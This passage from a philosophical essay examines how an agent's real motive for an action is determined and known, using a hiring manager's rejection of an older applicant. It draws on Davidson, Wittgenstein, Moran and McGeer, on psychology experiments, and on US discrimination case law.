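Schroeder thinks that the agent's sincere avowal can determine which of his reasons was his motive, as Davidson wanted causation to do. The man in the bicycle shop bought the bicycle for weekend rides if that is what he can honestly say when asked. If he first thought of buying it out of pity for the shopkeeper, and then came to care only about the rides, pity is part of the history of the purchase but not his reason for it. If he is aware of several good reasons and won't single out any of them, there is no single reason why he bought it. This account avoids the problem of deviant causal chains, but it allows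 his reason to be something that had no effect on what he did.

Wittgenstein's writings also suggest a less generous answer, which Queloz develops. He separates two questions in Davidson's argument: how people can tell which reason someone acted on, and what makes it true that he acted on that one. Wittgenstein imagined walking by a river with his student James Taylor, who suddenly stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may have subconsciously hated Wittgenstein. We would accept that he was pointing if there was a church steeple in view, he had never been unfriendly, and people knew him to be truthful. On Queloz's reading, these facts help us guess Taylor's reason and also help make it true that he acted on it. His reason is the one that makes the best sense of everything he says and does, and what he says his reason was counts for a great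 deal.

William Child, who defends the causal view, plausibly replies that people may use a pattern to find a reason even if causation is what makes it the reason. Similarly, birdwatchers tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how sustained it is, but it is a garden warbler's song because a garden warbler produced it. Queloz answers that this shows only that the causal view could be true. He is right, but relying on the pattern has its own problem. A manager who has long cared about experience may, just this once, turn someone down because of her age. The best overall account of him would then give the wrong reason for this decision.

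George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that the motive is the goal at which the behavior was directed. According to the lecture notes *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, Wilson starts from the claim that someone does a thing intentionally if and only if there is something he does it *in order to* do. Explanations of this kind are called teleological, from the Greek for "end". They handle the climber easily, because his hands did not loosen in order to achieve anything. The notes suggest that Davidson would probably have accepted Wilson's claim too, but would have analyzed "in order to" in causal terms. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* points out that Davidson's own explanations are teleological in form, because they mention an aim and a belief about how to reach it. The dispute is over whether anything causal has to lie behind that form.

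Sehon denies that everyday explanations of action are causal. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, he argues that if they were, everyday psychology would be reducible to physical science, which he thinks it is not. To decide which of two goals somebody had, one can ask what he would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a driver who needs gas and would also like a soda pulls in at a gas station. If he would have driven on had he seen that the pumps were closed, he stopped for the gas. A causalist will say that this is true only because his need for gas made him stop. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sehon's *Free Will and Action Explanation* lists a related objection, that the teleological account leaves it unclear what makes explanations in terms of goals true.

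Alfred Mele makes this point with a story about a man called Norm. Martians take over Norm's body and move it up a ladder just as he had planned to climb it, so that he thinks he is climbing. The movements seem to serve his goal, but he isn't doing anything. Sehon rejects the example. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, judges the dispute a stalemate, because causalists have no causal account of deviance and teleologists have trouble explaining what would have happened in other circumstances.

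Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that Wilson, Sehon and others have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal view on other grounds. He argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which is to be expected if reasons cause actions but otherwise looks like a staggering coincidence. This is a good argument that reasons generally have effects, but the colleague can't use it to work out which of the manager's two reasons had an effect on this occasion.

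### Queloz's reconciliation

Queloz proposes that reasons are not causes but that explanations by reasons are causal. This proposal depends on distinguishing a narrow notion of causal explanation from a wide one. A narrow causal explanation names or points to the event that was the cause, as in "the ice melted because the temperature rose." A wide one may mention only a feature of the situation that is connected with the cause. For example, "the driver was drunk" explains a crash even if nobody knows which event caused it.

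In the same way, the fact that the manager believed the applicant lacked experience can explain the rejection causally, because it shows why reading the second page of her file led him to turn her down. This resolves much of the dispute over whether a reason is the kind of thing that can be a cause. It helps less with Davidson's original problem, because the manager also believed that she was older than the other applicants, and the fact that he believed this could explain the rejection just as well. If Queloz appeals to the overall pattern of the manager's conduct to choose between the two beliefs, the pattern might favor one when the other actually led to the rejection. He would then have to say whether the pattern or the cause determines which belief was the motive.

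### When either reason would have been enough

Now suppose that the manager would have rejected anyone with so little experience, whatever her age, and anyone as old as this applicant, however experienced. There are four possible cases:

| | Younger applicant | Older applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough experience** | Interview | Rejection |
| **Too little experience** | Rejection | Rejection (the actual case) |

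A factor passes the counterfactual test if the action would have been different had that factor been different. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant he considers too old and too inexperienced. If she had been younger, he would still have rejected her for inexperience, and if she had been more experienced, he would still have rejected her for her age. He would have interviewed her only if both had been different. Neither factor passes the test, so if a motive had to pass it, he would have had no motive for rejecting her.

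The test gives the opposite result if he rejects people only when they are both inexperienced and older. He would then not have rejected her if either factor had been different, so both pass. In each case he could truthfully say that he turned her down for her age and her inexperience.

One can improve the test by removing one factor and then varying the other. Among younger applicants, experience makes the difference between an interview and a rejection, and among experienced applicants, age does. Each factor is therefore enough by itself to make him reject someone, but the test still doesn't show which of them he acted on here. He may have weighed both. He may have seen her date of birth on the first page and stopped before reaching her work history, or he may have read the work history first and never reached the date of birth. All three possibilities fit the same table. To choose between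 them, the colleague needs to know how he went through the file, and not only what he would have decided about a different one. She could ask about timing, for instance. If he stopped at the date of birth, he would have spent longer reading the file of a younger applicant with the same work history, even though he would still have rejected her.

Davidson discussed a similar problem about freedom. A man may do something by choice even though other forces would have made him do it if he had not chosen to. Davidson held that he still acts intentionally, because without his choice he would have done the same thing but not intentionally. In the same way, the manager may have acted on the applicant's inexperience even if her age would have led him to reject her anyway. "She lacked experience" would then be a true statement of his motive, but it would mislead a colleague who took it to mean that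 she would have got an interview with a few more years of work.

According to Queloz, Wittgenstein allowed that two very different motives, such as love and hatred, might both correctly explain one action. Queloz suspects that the causal theory creates the demand for a single effective reason. But the theory doesn't require there to be only one, because two reasons can both be causes, just as two people can together push a car that either could have moved alone.

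### When a sincere avowal is false

Suppose the manager says sincerely, "It was her experience, and her age had nothing to do with it." On Davidson's account, the first part is false if his thoughts about her experience did not cause the rejection, or caused it only in some deviant way. The second part is false if her age was also a reason that moved him, even if her inexperience would have been enough. In Davidson's example, a man who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive made him do it. Davidson noted that such mistakes are most likely when one motive pleases the agent and the other does not. Self-deception is then an ordinary error about a cause, and other people may be able to correct it.

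For Wilson and Sehon, the avowal is false if the manager was not trying to get an experienced recruit. A self-deceived manager pursues a goal that he doesn't admit to himself, and it may show in what he does when circumstances change. If an experienced older applicant appears, he may decide that the job needs a qualification nobody had mentioned. The manager in the table, though, will reject older people who have experience and younger people who lack it, which suggests that he has both goals in general. It doesn't show whether he was pursuing both when he read this particular file.

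If the pattern of someone's conduct settles his reason, the reason he gives is false when it fits badly with the rest of what he says and does. Queloz treats self-deception in this way. A manager who cites experience but regularly invites inexperienced people in their twenties is wrong about himself, however sincere he is. Queloz concedes that there may also be no correct answer, because someone could be so changeable that no reason fits him better than another. He thinks Davidson would have to agree, since Davidson too held that we can attribute beliefs and desires only to people who are largely consistent.

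On Schroeder's account, "her experience" is the manager's reason if he is sincere and the decision is recent, unless his conduct is too confused for anyone to attribute a reason to him. An example of such confusion is someone who turns the music down for the neighbors' sake while showing that he knows they are away. If the manager is deceiving himself, his dislike of older people is only a cause of his being so hard on her record. His statement that "her age had nothing to do with it" could still be false if he means it as a claim about causes.

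Schroeder adds that sincerity may require the agent to reflect carefully on his views and beliefs. This makes the account more plausible, because a manager who has never asked himself whether he minds working with older people has little authority on the subject. But it also means that honesty in the usual sense is not enough. His colleague would have to find out whether he had reflected carefully enough, and she probably could not do that by asking him.

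## How do agents know their own motives?

The manager answers his colleague at once. She would think it strange if he first looked through his notes or asked whether anyone saw him frown. He has first-person authority, so she will normally take his word for it. The philosopher McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, adds that to have this authority he must be sane, sincere and not badly distracted. Other people can still overrule him if his conduct counts heavily against what he said, but they will want to know how he came to be wrong about himself.

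Philosophers and psychologists have given at least five accounts of where the manager's answer comes from, and each should lead the colleague to expect different mistakes. Most of these accounts began as explanations of how people know what they believe or want. *Knowing our Reasons* treats knowledge of one's motivating reasons as a further topic. This knowledge is harder to explain because the manager has to know both that he wanted an experienced recruit and that this was why he rejected the applicant.

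### Inner observation

The most familiar idea is that an agent knows his motives by looking inward. If he wants a competent recruit, he notices that wish and reports it. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an equally informed observer lacks. Few of them now imagine anything like an inner eye. McGeer describes a version associated with David Armstrong, in which a mechanism below the level of thought tracks a person's mental states and produces beliefs about them, much as people sense the position of their limbs.

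On this view a motive and the belief about it are separate, so either can occur without the other. The manager may miss a motive because his attention was elsewhere, or mistake irritation for a concern about standards. But errors of inner observation would have no particular tendency to produce respectable answers. If he failed to notice his dislike of older applicants, we would expect him to say that he didn't know why he had rejected her, or to say something odd, not to give exactly the explanation that managers usually give. If people's mistakes about their motives are mostly plausible ones, inner observation can't fully explain how they form beliefs about their motives.

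A more serious problem is that an agent can notice a motive without noticing what it caused. Schroeder says that we can't follow psychological causes by introspection as we might follow the paths of billiard balls. He can report a train of thought fairly reliably, as when a tune reminds him of an old friend, the friend of their school, and the school of a book on architecture, which he picks up. But long-standing wishes don't pass through the mind in order like this. Suppose that when he bought his bicycle, he wanted weekend rides but also wanted his neighbors to think him sporty. Perhaps he would never have bought it without the second wish, and the rides were only a respectable pretext. He could be well aware of both wishes and still be unable to tell whether this was so.

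The manager is in the same position if he notices both his concern about experience and his unease about the applicant's age. A defender of inner observation can reply that a mechanism for tracking wishes might also track which of them leads to an action, since people seem to know directly that a noise made them jump. This may be true, but a startle involves one sudden event and one obvious response, whereas the manager's decision had several possible sources that had been with him for years. The reply is most convincing if he reasoned in words, thinking "only eight months in the job" and then "no". He can report that sequence, but the first thought may still not have caused the second.

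### Inference from conduct and circumstances

Ryle held that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. On this view, a manager knows more about his own motives than a colleague does because he has seen more of his own behavior, but he has no special method for discovering them.

The American psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea into self-perception theory in the 1960s and 1970s. He proposed that when people's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they infer their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, as an onlooker would. He applied this to an experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) gave students a dull task and paid them to tell the next student that it was enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that the students who had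 lied for so little felt uncomfortable about it and changed their opinion of the task to relieve the discomfort. Bem thought they reasoned like onlookers, who would assume that someone paid $20 to praise a task is probably doing it for the money, but that someone paid $1 probably means it. When he described the situation to other people and asked them to guess the students' attitudes, their guesses followed the same pattern. This shows that inference could have produced the students' ratings, but doesn't prove that it did.

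The philosopher Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, defends a more general theory that people know their own attitudes by applying to themselves the "mindreading" capacities they use to work out what others think and want. De Bruin (2016), in *First-person Folk Psychology*, explains that Carruthers thinks a single mechanism uses sensory information to do both. The mechanism has more information in one's own case, including bodily sensations, mental images and inner speech, so knowing oneself differs from knowing others in degree.

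Suppose the words "not much here" went through the manager's head as he put the file aside. He remembers them, knows that managers care about experience, and concludes that he rejected the applicant for lack of it. But he has to interpret the words, just as he would a colleague's muttered remark, and he may have been reacting to a short cover letter. On an inferential account, he will tend to make the same mistakes as a well-informed onlooker. He will pick a motive that fits the scene when something else moved him, and he will overlook the late hour because nobody thinks of it as a reason to reject someone. He won't be able to tell his correct explanations from his incorrect ones, since the same process produces both. Confabulation is therefore unsurprising on this account, and psychologists have tested for it by comparing people's stated reasons with known causes of their choices.

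The obvious objection is that the manager doesn't seem to infer anything. He answers immediately, and he would feel no less sure if he had never rejected anyone before. McGeer points out that people sound different when they do draw conclusions from their own behavior, as in "I guess I am a bit angry with her, given what I just did". Someone who says this is judging his motives as an onlooker would, without his usual authority about them. If people always knew their motives by inference, we might expect all their explanations to sound like that.

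Carruthers can reply that most inference is fast and unconscious. People see at a glance that a friend is annoyed, and they understand a sentence without noticing that they have worked out its grammar. "I guess I am angry" sounds strange because it implies that the speaker is aware of his evidence, and usually he isn't. Stock answers also come easily. Managers often say "She lacked experience", so it would come to mind quickly whether or not it was true. This is a good reply, and it should worry the colleague, because it makes the speed and confidence of the manager's answer very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

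It is harder to explain how he can know his motive before he acts. If somebody interrupts him while he is still holding the file, he can say why he is about to reject her. Inner speech and imagery may give him enough evidence, but then the theory depends heavily on how much of them he has. The theory implies that a manager who turns people down without any inner speech or imagery should be about as uncertain of his motives as his colleague is.

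### Transparency

Inner observation and inference both make the manager a spectator of his own mind. The American philosopher Richard Moran thinks this leaves out something essential, and McGeer retells his argument. Imagine a woman who detects all her mental states with perfect accuracy but has no power to affect them. She would know her own mind as a telepath knows someone else's, yet something would be badly wrong with her as an agent, because nothing she thought or wanted would be her own doing. McGeer acknowledges that a defender of inner observation may reply that he never set out to explain responsibility. The manager's colleague might not mind the omission either, because she wants to know what led to the rejection, and someone like this woman would be about as good an informant as she could hope for.

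Moran's alternative starts from an observation by Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A man asked whether he believes there will be a third world war thinks about the state of the world rather than about himself. According to Moran's "transparency condition", which de Bruin quotes, someone answering in the first person treats the question of whether he believes something as equivalent to the question of whether it is true.

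This is puzzling because, as *The Puzzle of Transparency* points out, the geopolitical evidence about a war is not evidence about anybody's beliefs. Moran answers that a rational person settles what he believes by reaching a conclusion about the evidence, so he doesn't need to search his mind for the belief afterward.

For motives, the corresponding question is what reasons there are for the action. If the colleague interrupts while the manager is deciding, the manager can look at the file and say that the applicant has too little experience. If he then decides on that basis, he has stated his reason correctly without examining himself. He will be wrong if his conclusion doesn't guide his decision. De Bruin gives the example of a smoker who repeatedly goes through the arguments and always concludes that he should stop, but still smokes. Similarly, the manager might conclude that age is irrelevant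 and still be put off by it.

The colleague, however, is asking about last Tuesday. Suppose the manager has since discovered that the applicant invented one of her references. This is a strong reason to reject her, but it can't be why he rejected her, because he didn't know it then. He could instead ask himself which of the facts he knew at the time were good reasons to reject her. Even then, he would learn only which of those facts he now finds convincing. They are the facts he acted on only if his outlook hasn't changed and if, on Tuesday, he acted on what he found convincing.

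A discreditable motive is even harder for him to find this way. If the manager believes age should never count against an applicant, he can go through every reason he sees for rejecting her without considering her age. He will say "experience" whether or not her age influenced him, so his answer doesn't help us tell whether it did.

But some discreditable motives are easy to find by this method. A man taking revenge may know that he shouldn't, yet still be attracted by the harm to his enemy. If he asks himself what the rejection has going for it, he immediately thinks, "she'll be miserable." Transparency can therefore reveal a bad motive to an agent who still feels its appeal, but not to one who has disowned the motive or never took the factor to be a point in favor of what he did.

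Moran allows that a person can also learn of an attitude without transparency, from evidence about himself, as a patient may learn of his resentment from a therapist, but he regards such a person as alienated from that attitude. He also denies that first-person authority means always knowing best. In a passage that both McGeer and de Bruin quote, he says that what a person thinks about something is "up to him". Similarly, *Expressing First-Person Authority* defends deferring to people's statements about their attitudes on the ground that they have the authority to determine those attitudes. These are good replies if the manager is saying what he now thinks of the applicant, but they don't cover his account of what he acted on last Tuesday, because that is no longer up to him.

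Critics also object that Moran makes people out to be too rational. Moran (2007) replies that the critics' picture of reason is too rationalistic, since reason takes many forms, some more articulate than others. So a manager may be responding to something real in an application before he can say what it is. This reply helps explain hunches, but not a motive that he would reject as soon as he put it into words.

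### Anscombe's knowledge without observation

For Anscombe, too, the manager knows why he is acting without gathering evidence about himself, but he doesn't need to consider the merits of the rejection either. He knows it *in* acting, because he is carrying out a purpose. Her best-known illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the man has picked up margarine when his own list says butter, the mistake is in what he did. The manager's knowledge of his action is like the shopping list. If he means to reject the applicant and clicks "invite" by accident, he is mistaken in what he does, not about what he intended.

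In *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, McGinn explains how anyone could know something in this way, without evidence, by using Wittgenstein's example of a man who watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims, "Now I can go on." Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 has just occurred to him, but he could have thought of it without understanding how to use it. He is entitled to say that he can go on because he has learned algebra and used such formulas before. He doesn't cite this training as evidence, but speaks from the ability it gave him. Similarly, a manager who has learned to sift applications can say what he is doing and what for, much as a chess player can say that he is protecting his bishop.

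Opponents have looked for people who act intentionally without such knowledge. Speaks discusses someone who presses hard while writing to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell until afterwards whether he has succeeded. If he has, he made ten copies intentionally but did not know he was doing so. Kieran Setiya would therefore require only that an agent who does something intentionally be doing *something* he believes he is doing. The man with the carbon paper meets this condition because he knows he is writing and pressing hard.

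Speaks thinks that self-deception is a worse difficulty. A self-deceived person acts intentionally but has false beliefs about why, and Speaks sees no way for Anscombe's definition of intentional action to accommodate this. One might weaken her claim about reasons as Setiya weakens her claim about actions. The self-deceived manager still knows some of his aims. He knows that he is turning the applicant down to shorten the list, even if he doesn't know that he is also keeping an older woman out of his department. This preserves a connection between acting and knowing why, but the colleague could trust him only about his immediate aim and not about the motive behind it, which is what she cares about.

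We should expect that an agent will rarely be wrong about what he is doing or about the next step in his plan, but will more often be wrong about why he adopted the plan.

### McGeer's commitment view

McGeer agrees with Moran that people have authority over their minds because they shape them, and she calls this authority "maker's knowledge". But she thinks people often need help to act on their conclusions. A trainee pilot flying in cloud may know she should trust her instruments and still feel sure the plane is level when they show it turning. So she arranges for warning buzzers and an attentive copilot. Moran would count these measures as external manipulation, in which the pilot treats herself as an object to manage, but McGeer sees them as part of how a sensible person takes charge of her own mind.

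On this account, a person who says what he wants or thinks commits himself to act accordingly, and other people hold him to it. A failure of self-knowledge will therefore often resemble a broken promise. If the manager says "I go by experience" and then invites a charming 25-year-old who has none, his colleague has grounds to object. The manager can then admit that he was wrong, explain the exception, apologize, or change what he does. He shows his authority partly in how he repairs the mismatch between what he said and what he did.

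McGeer's main example is the Reverend Farebrother in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother secretly loves Mary Garth, who has agreed to marry the irresponsible Fred Vincy only if Fred mends his ways. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let Fred ruin his chances. Instead he tells Fred about the temptation, because he thinks this is the best way to hold himself to his better intention. Lydgate, the town's young doctor, suspects Farebrother of a weak will, but McGeer finds him wise and, here, close to heroic. By contrast, she thinks somebody who relies on reasoning alone can argue himself into deep self-deception, because he has no habit of seeing himself as he sees other people.

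The example also shows that a person who confesses a motive need not be committing himself to that motive. Farebrother admits that he wants Fred to fail, and by admitting it he commits himself to not acting on the wish. A manager who said "I think her age put me off, so please check my next few decisions" would be doing the same. Transparency doesn't give him a similar way to know such a motive if he doesn't see her age as a point against her.

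But a commitment concerns the future. The manager may say that he rejected the applicant for lack of experience and from then on judge everyone strictly by experience. That would make him the sort of manager he said he was, but it wouldn't change what moved him to reject the applicant. It would also make his explanation harder to check, because his later decisions would fit it whether it was true or false.

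McGeer could reply that the decision came after many earlier commitments. If the man who made it told his colleagues two years ago that he goes by experience, and they have held him to it since, he probably went by experience on Tuesday too. That seems right, and the colleague can check how long he has lived by his explanation. An explanation he has lived by for years is better evidence of his motive than one he first gave after the applicant complained.

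### The delay between the act and the question

If the colleague asks the manager while he is still reading the file, he can say what he is doing and why. If she asks a month later, he has to remember what moved him or reconstruct it from what he still knows. Remembering and reconstructing can feel alike to him, and his answer may mix them.

Some of the manager's evidence also disappears faster than the rest. By Friday he may have forgotten the words that went through his head on Tuesday, but the file and the rejection letter remain, and his colleague can read those too. If Carruthers is right, the manager's advantage over her therefore shrinks with time, until his explanation is hardly better than hers would be. He may not become any less confident, and on Bem's theory he might even become more so, because each time he says "it was her experience" he adds to the behavior from which he infers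 that it was.

Schroeder is less troubled by delay. If the colleague is asking the manager to justify the rejection, Schroeder thinks it may not matter when the manager first thought of the justification. The timing matters a good deal if the colleague wants to know what led to the rejection. According to Gascón's *Why Did You Really Do It?*, psychologists have found that the reasons people give afterwards are often rationalizations of decisions that were influenced by other factors they were unaware of.

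Wittgenstein thought that reporting a past intention was unlike replaying a recording. Someone who says "for a moment I was going to deceive him" usually has only scraps to recall, and these alone would not amount to an intention. McGinn explains that for Wittgenstein such a person is reacting to the incident now, and revealing something about himself. She concludes that there is no distinction between a true report of one's motives and a truthful one, though she adds that others will also consider how well the report fits the surrounding evidence. This seems too strong. If the manager sincerely says in May that he was worried about her experience, and a note in his handwriting from April reads "strong record, but 58", he is being truthful but has very probably misremembered.

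A note the manager made at the time is useful because it doesn't change when his opinions do, although he may have written it with a future complaint in mind. If there is no note, the colleague should ask soon. A manager may find it easier to admit a bad motive later, when he no longer has to defend the decision. But if he has forgotten the motive by then, he will be inferring it from his record, which other people can also examine.

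### What an avowal is evidence of

The accounts can be combined, because the manager might know his immediate aim, infer a deeper motive, and commit himself to doing better. But they differ over what his colleague learns when he says, a month after the decision, "It was her lack of experience."

| Account | What his avowal is mainly evidence of | When it is a poor guide to his past motive |
|---|---|---|
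| **Inner observation** | A motive that he detected at the time and now remembers | Several motives were present and he couldn't detect which one led to the decision |
| **Inference** | What an onlooker would conclude with access to his remembered thoughts and sensations | The most plausible motive was not the real one |
| **Transparency** | What he now thinks spoke for rejecting her | His outlook has changed, or he disowns the motive |
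| **Knowledge without observation** | The aim with which he took himself to be acting | He was deceiving himself, or has forgotten |
| **Commitment** | How he will treat the next applicants | He made the commitment only after the decision |

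## How are motives found without asking the agent?

If the manager has left the company or his colleague no longer believes him, she has to explain his decision from other evidence. She will find causes easier to establish than motives, because she can test for a cause without knowing what he was thinking.

### Testing for an influence

Suppose researchers send the manager 200 made-up applications over a year. The applications describe equally good records, but half of them, chosen at random, give the applicant's age as 32 and the rest give it as 58. He invites 40 of the 100 younger applicants to an interview and 25 of the 100 older ones. If age made no difference to him, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in forty, so the result is good evidence that age influenced him.

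This method applies the counterfactual test to many decisions. The manager can't read the same file for the first time with two different dates of birth, so the researchers compare groups of similar files, which tells them less about any single rejection. He turned down 75 of the 100 older applicants. If being older never helped anyone, about 15 of those 75, or one in five, would have got an interview at 32. But he may sometimes have preferred an older applicant, for jobs that he thought needed someone steady. More than 15 people must then have lost an interview because of their age to produce the same overall gap. The number could be as high as 40, since he would have invited only about 40 of the 100 had they been younger. The probability that age decided a particular older applicant's rejection could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 53%.

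The experiment doesn't show that age was his motive, either. If researchers instead varied whether identical applications arrived at nine in the morning or six in the evening, they might find a gap of the same size, but nobody would conclude that the hour was his reason for rejecting anyone. Age could likewise have affected his decisions by making him read less patiently. He may also have nothing against older people. In *With malice toward none* (2014), the psychologists Greenwald and Pettigrew argue that favoritism towards one's own group causes more discrimination in the United States than hostility to other groups does, and that people often don't notice their own favoritism. A manager of 35 might overlook a thin résumé from someone who reminds him of himself, and the results would look the same.

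Experiments can narrow down the possible motives, because people with different motives react differently when circumstances change. If an employer turns down older applicants because he expects them to retire soon, he should stop doing so when the job is a six-month contract. If age matters to him only because it makes gaps in a work record look worse, he should treat older and younger applicants without gaps alike.

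A pattern of choices can reveal two preferences that pull in opposite directions. Cunningham and de Quidt, in *Implicit Preferences*, imagine a hiring manager who always picks the woman when a man and a woman have the same qualifications, and always picks the man when their qualifications differ. Suppose Ann and Adam have degrees, while Beth and Bob have trade certificates. The manager prefers Ann to Adam, Adam to Beth, Beth to Bob, and Bob to Ann. These choices form a circle, so no ranking of the four people could explain them. Cunningham and de Quidt say that such a manager has an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men, meaning one whose influence grows when the candidates differ in more than sex. But they show that this pattern can come from following rules, wanting to make an impression, or unnoticed associations, so the choices alone don't show why the manager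 has the implicit preference.

### Supplying an excuse

Snyder, Kleck, Strenta and Mentzer (1979), in *Avoidance of the Handicapped*, used a similar pattern to look for a motive that people would want to hide. They asked participants to watch and evaluate a film on one of two monitors, which were separated by a partition. Someone working for the researchers was already sitting in front of each monitor, and one of these two people appeared to be disabled. When both monitors showed the same film, 58% of participants sat beside the person who appeared disabled, compared with only 17% when the films were different.

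A choice of films lets people avoid a disabled person without making it obvious, because they can seem to be choosing a film. It gives them no new reason to avoid the person. So if more people move away when they have this excuse, some of them presumably wanted to already and would otherwise have held back because of how it would look. A preference for one film can't explain the result, provided that each film plays beside the disabled person equally often.

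Only 17% of the participants who had an excuse sat beside the disabled person, whereas about half would have done so if they had cared only about the films. This counts against the explanation that they were just watching what they liked, while the participants without an excuse were going out of their way to be kind.

The result reveals little about any one participant, though, because some of those who sat elsewhere did want to see the other film. It also doesn't show what kind of motive the rest had. *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes* (2003) cites this experiment and mentions both disgust and anxiety among people's reactions to disability. Someone who finds disability repellent and someone who is afraid of saying the wrong thing will choose the same seat. It is also unclear whom the excuse is meant to convince. If it is meant for other people, it should affect participants' choices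 less when they are sure that nobody will know where they sat. If it still affects their choices then, they may be hiding the motive from themselves.

The colleague could adapt the method to the manager by giving him pairs of applicants, one older and one younger. In some pairs their records would be alike, and in others one would have more experience and the other better training. If he chooses the older applicant about half the time in the first kind of pair but hardly ever in the second, whichever applicant has the experience, he is probably using the records as an excuse to reject older applicants. He doesn't have to explain himself. But whoever designs such a test has to know which excuses people find respectable, and learns that mostly by listening to the reasons people give.

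### How courts infer a motive

Courts face real versions of the manager's case, because whether an employer broke the law can depend on why it rejected someone. In the United States, the usual method comes from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). An aircraft manufacturer had laid off Green, a black mechanic. He believed the company's hiring practices were racist, and he and other protesters stalled their cars on the roads to its plant during the morning rush. When the company later advertised for mechanics, he applied. It rejected him, citing the protest, but he said the reason was his race.

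The Court set out three steps. Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, and that the company rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to state a legitimate reason for rejecting him, and his protest counted as one. Finally, Green had to have a fair chance to show that this reason was a pretext. The Court said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something equally serious to it would be especially relevant. This comparison resembles the matched-application test, but it is less exact because it uses real people, and no two are alike. Green could also use the company's earlier treatment of him, its reaction to his lawful civil rights work, and its hiring statistics, although the Court warned that statistics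 might not settle an individual decision.

Comparisons can distinguish between two motives even when a company's stated reason fits both. In the Fifth Circuit case *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (2026), a man who was Jewish by both ancestry and religion had applied to open a branch of a car-repair chain. An employee told him by phone that the company was ending the process because he was Jewish. The law he sued under forbids racial discrimination but not religious discrimination, so the court had to decide which kind had occurred. All of the company's more than 250 franchisees were Christians, and at least two of them were ethnic Jews. The court found no evidence that the company had rejected him for his ancestry. Two people are a small sample, but they are the relevant comparison because they shared his ancestry and not his religion.

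Often no colleague is a close enough match. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, traditionally required a claimant to find a colleague who was similar "in all material respects". According to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Reaffirms Holistic Review of Discrimination Claims at Summary Judgment* (2026), it has moved towards asking whether the evidence as a whole forms a "convincing mosaic". In the case the article describes, two Black laborers and a white coworker refused a drug test and lost their jobs. The company paid only the white man for the full shift and took only him back. He had a different job and had worked there longer, but the court still counted the difference in treatment as evidence.

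A claimant who proves that the stated reason was false has not proved what the real one was. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for dismissing a black supervisor but thought a personal grudge might have been the cause. The Supreme Court held that the judge did not have to find for the supervisor, although disbelief in an employer's reasons can support a finding of discrimination. If the manager lied about the applicant's experience, he may have been hiding a promise to give his nephew the job.

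The three steps also work badly when the stated reason is true but was not the only one. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), everyone accepted that she had been harsh with staff and that the firm cared about this. But one partner had recommended "a course at charm school", and the man who explained the decision to her advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Four of the nine justices said she had to prove that her sex played a motivating part, meaning that if someone had asked the firm for its reasons at the moment of the decision and it had answered truthfully, one reason would have been that she was a woman.

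The justices defined a motive by what an employer would truthfully say if asked for its reasons. No court ever hears that answer, so they used other evidence to work out what it would have been. The definition covers what an employer knowingly took into account, but it doesn't obviously cover a manager who, without noticing, sees every gap in an older person's record as a warning, since his truthful answer would be "experience". Yet the same justices held that an employer who acts on a belief that women must not be aggressive acts on the basis of sex. A partner who calls a woman abrasive for behavior that he would call forceful in a man may honestly think that her sex had nothing to do with it, in which case his truthful answer wouldn't reveal the kind of stereotyping that worried the justices.

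The four justices also distinguished a motivating factor from a but-for cause, a factor that passes the counterfactual test. Hopkins did not have to show that her sex was a but-for cause. Once she showed that it played a part, the firm had to prove that it would have decided the same way without considering it, normally with some objective evidence. Justice White would have accepted the employer's own credible testimony. The four justices found this "baffling" in a case where the court had already rejected the employer's testimony about its motives.

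Congress changed the rule in 1991. An employer is now liable if race, sex, religion or national origin was a motivating factor, and proving that it would have made the same decision anyway only limits what the claimant can recover. But in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a claimant under the federal age discrimination statute must show that age was a but-for cause. If the manager held both the applicant's age and her inexperience against her, and would have rejected her for either alone, she would lose. Her age was one of his motives, but he would also have rejected a younger person with her record. If he had held her race against her instead of her age, she could win, though the court could not make him hire her or pay her damages.

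The three-step method has survived, but it has powerful critics. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) reports that courts also apply it to age cases. In *Ames*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts may not demand extra evidence from claimants who belong to a majority group. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, added that the method has no basis in the statute and does not account for mixed motives. Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2 the McDonnell Douglas Doctrine* explains that one later petition asked why a claimant should have to disprove the employer's reason when the statute allows for more than one, which seems a fair complaint. The National Law Review's *Debate Over McDonnell Douglas Burden-Shifting Framework Continues* (2026) reports that the Court declined to hear that case on October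 5, 2026. It turned away another such case two weeks later, according to Elletson's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* (2026).

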